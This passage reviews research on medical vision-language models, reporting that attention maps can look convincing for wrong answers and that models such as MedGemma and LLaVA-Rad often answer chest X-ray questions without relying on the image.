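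A convincing map can also accompany a wrong answer. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) collected pairs of medical scans for which a model answered the same question correctly on one scan and wrongly on the other. The attention maps for the two answers were similar in CT scans of the liver and in MRI scans of the brain and breast. However, the paper compared the maps using cosine similarity, which can overstate how alike smooth maps are. These maps, too, show attention rather than backward relevance.

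In some cases a model can answer correctly without the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compares models with radiologists on 80 cases. One radiologist answered 81.3% correctly, while a text-only version of MedGemma, which received no X-ray, answered 83.8% correctly. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 76%. The paper also reports a causal grounding rate, which measures how much correct answers depended on the image evidence. This rate was 0% for the text-only model, 23.1% for the radiologist and 43.4% for a version of MedGemma that received the X-ray. That version answered only 66.3% of the cases correctly.

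A model that receives an X-ray can behave much like the text-only one. *Attention Without Grounding* cites companion work in which LLaVA-Rad, another chest X-ray model, gave the same answer from the text alone in 99.1% of cases. Software can still compute a map for such an answer, and scaling the map to its own maximum can produce a bright spot on the lung. Running the model again without the image would show that the answer doesn't depend on it, which comparing the bright spot with a radiologist's outline would not reveal.
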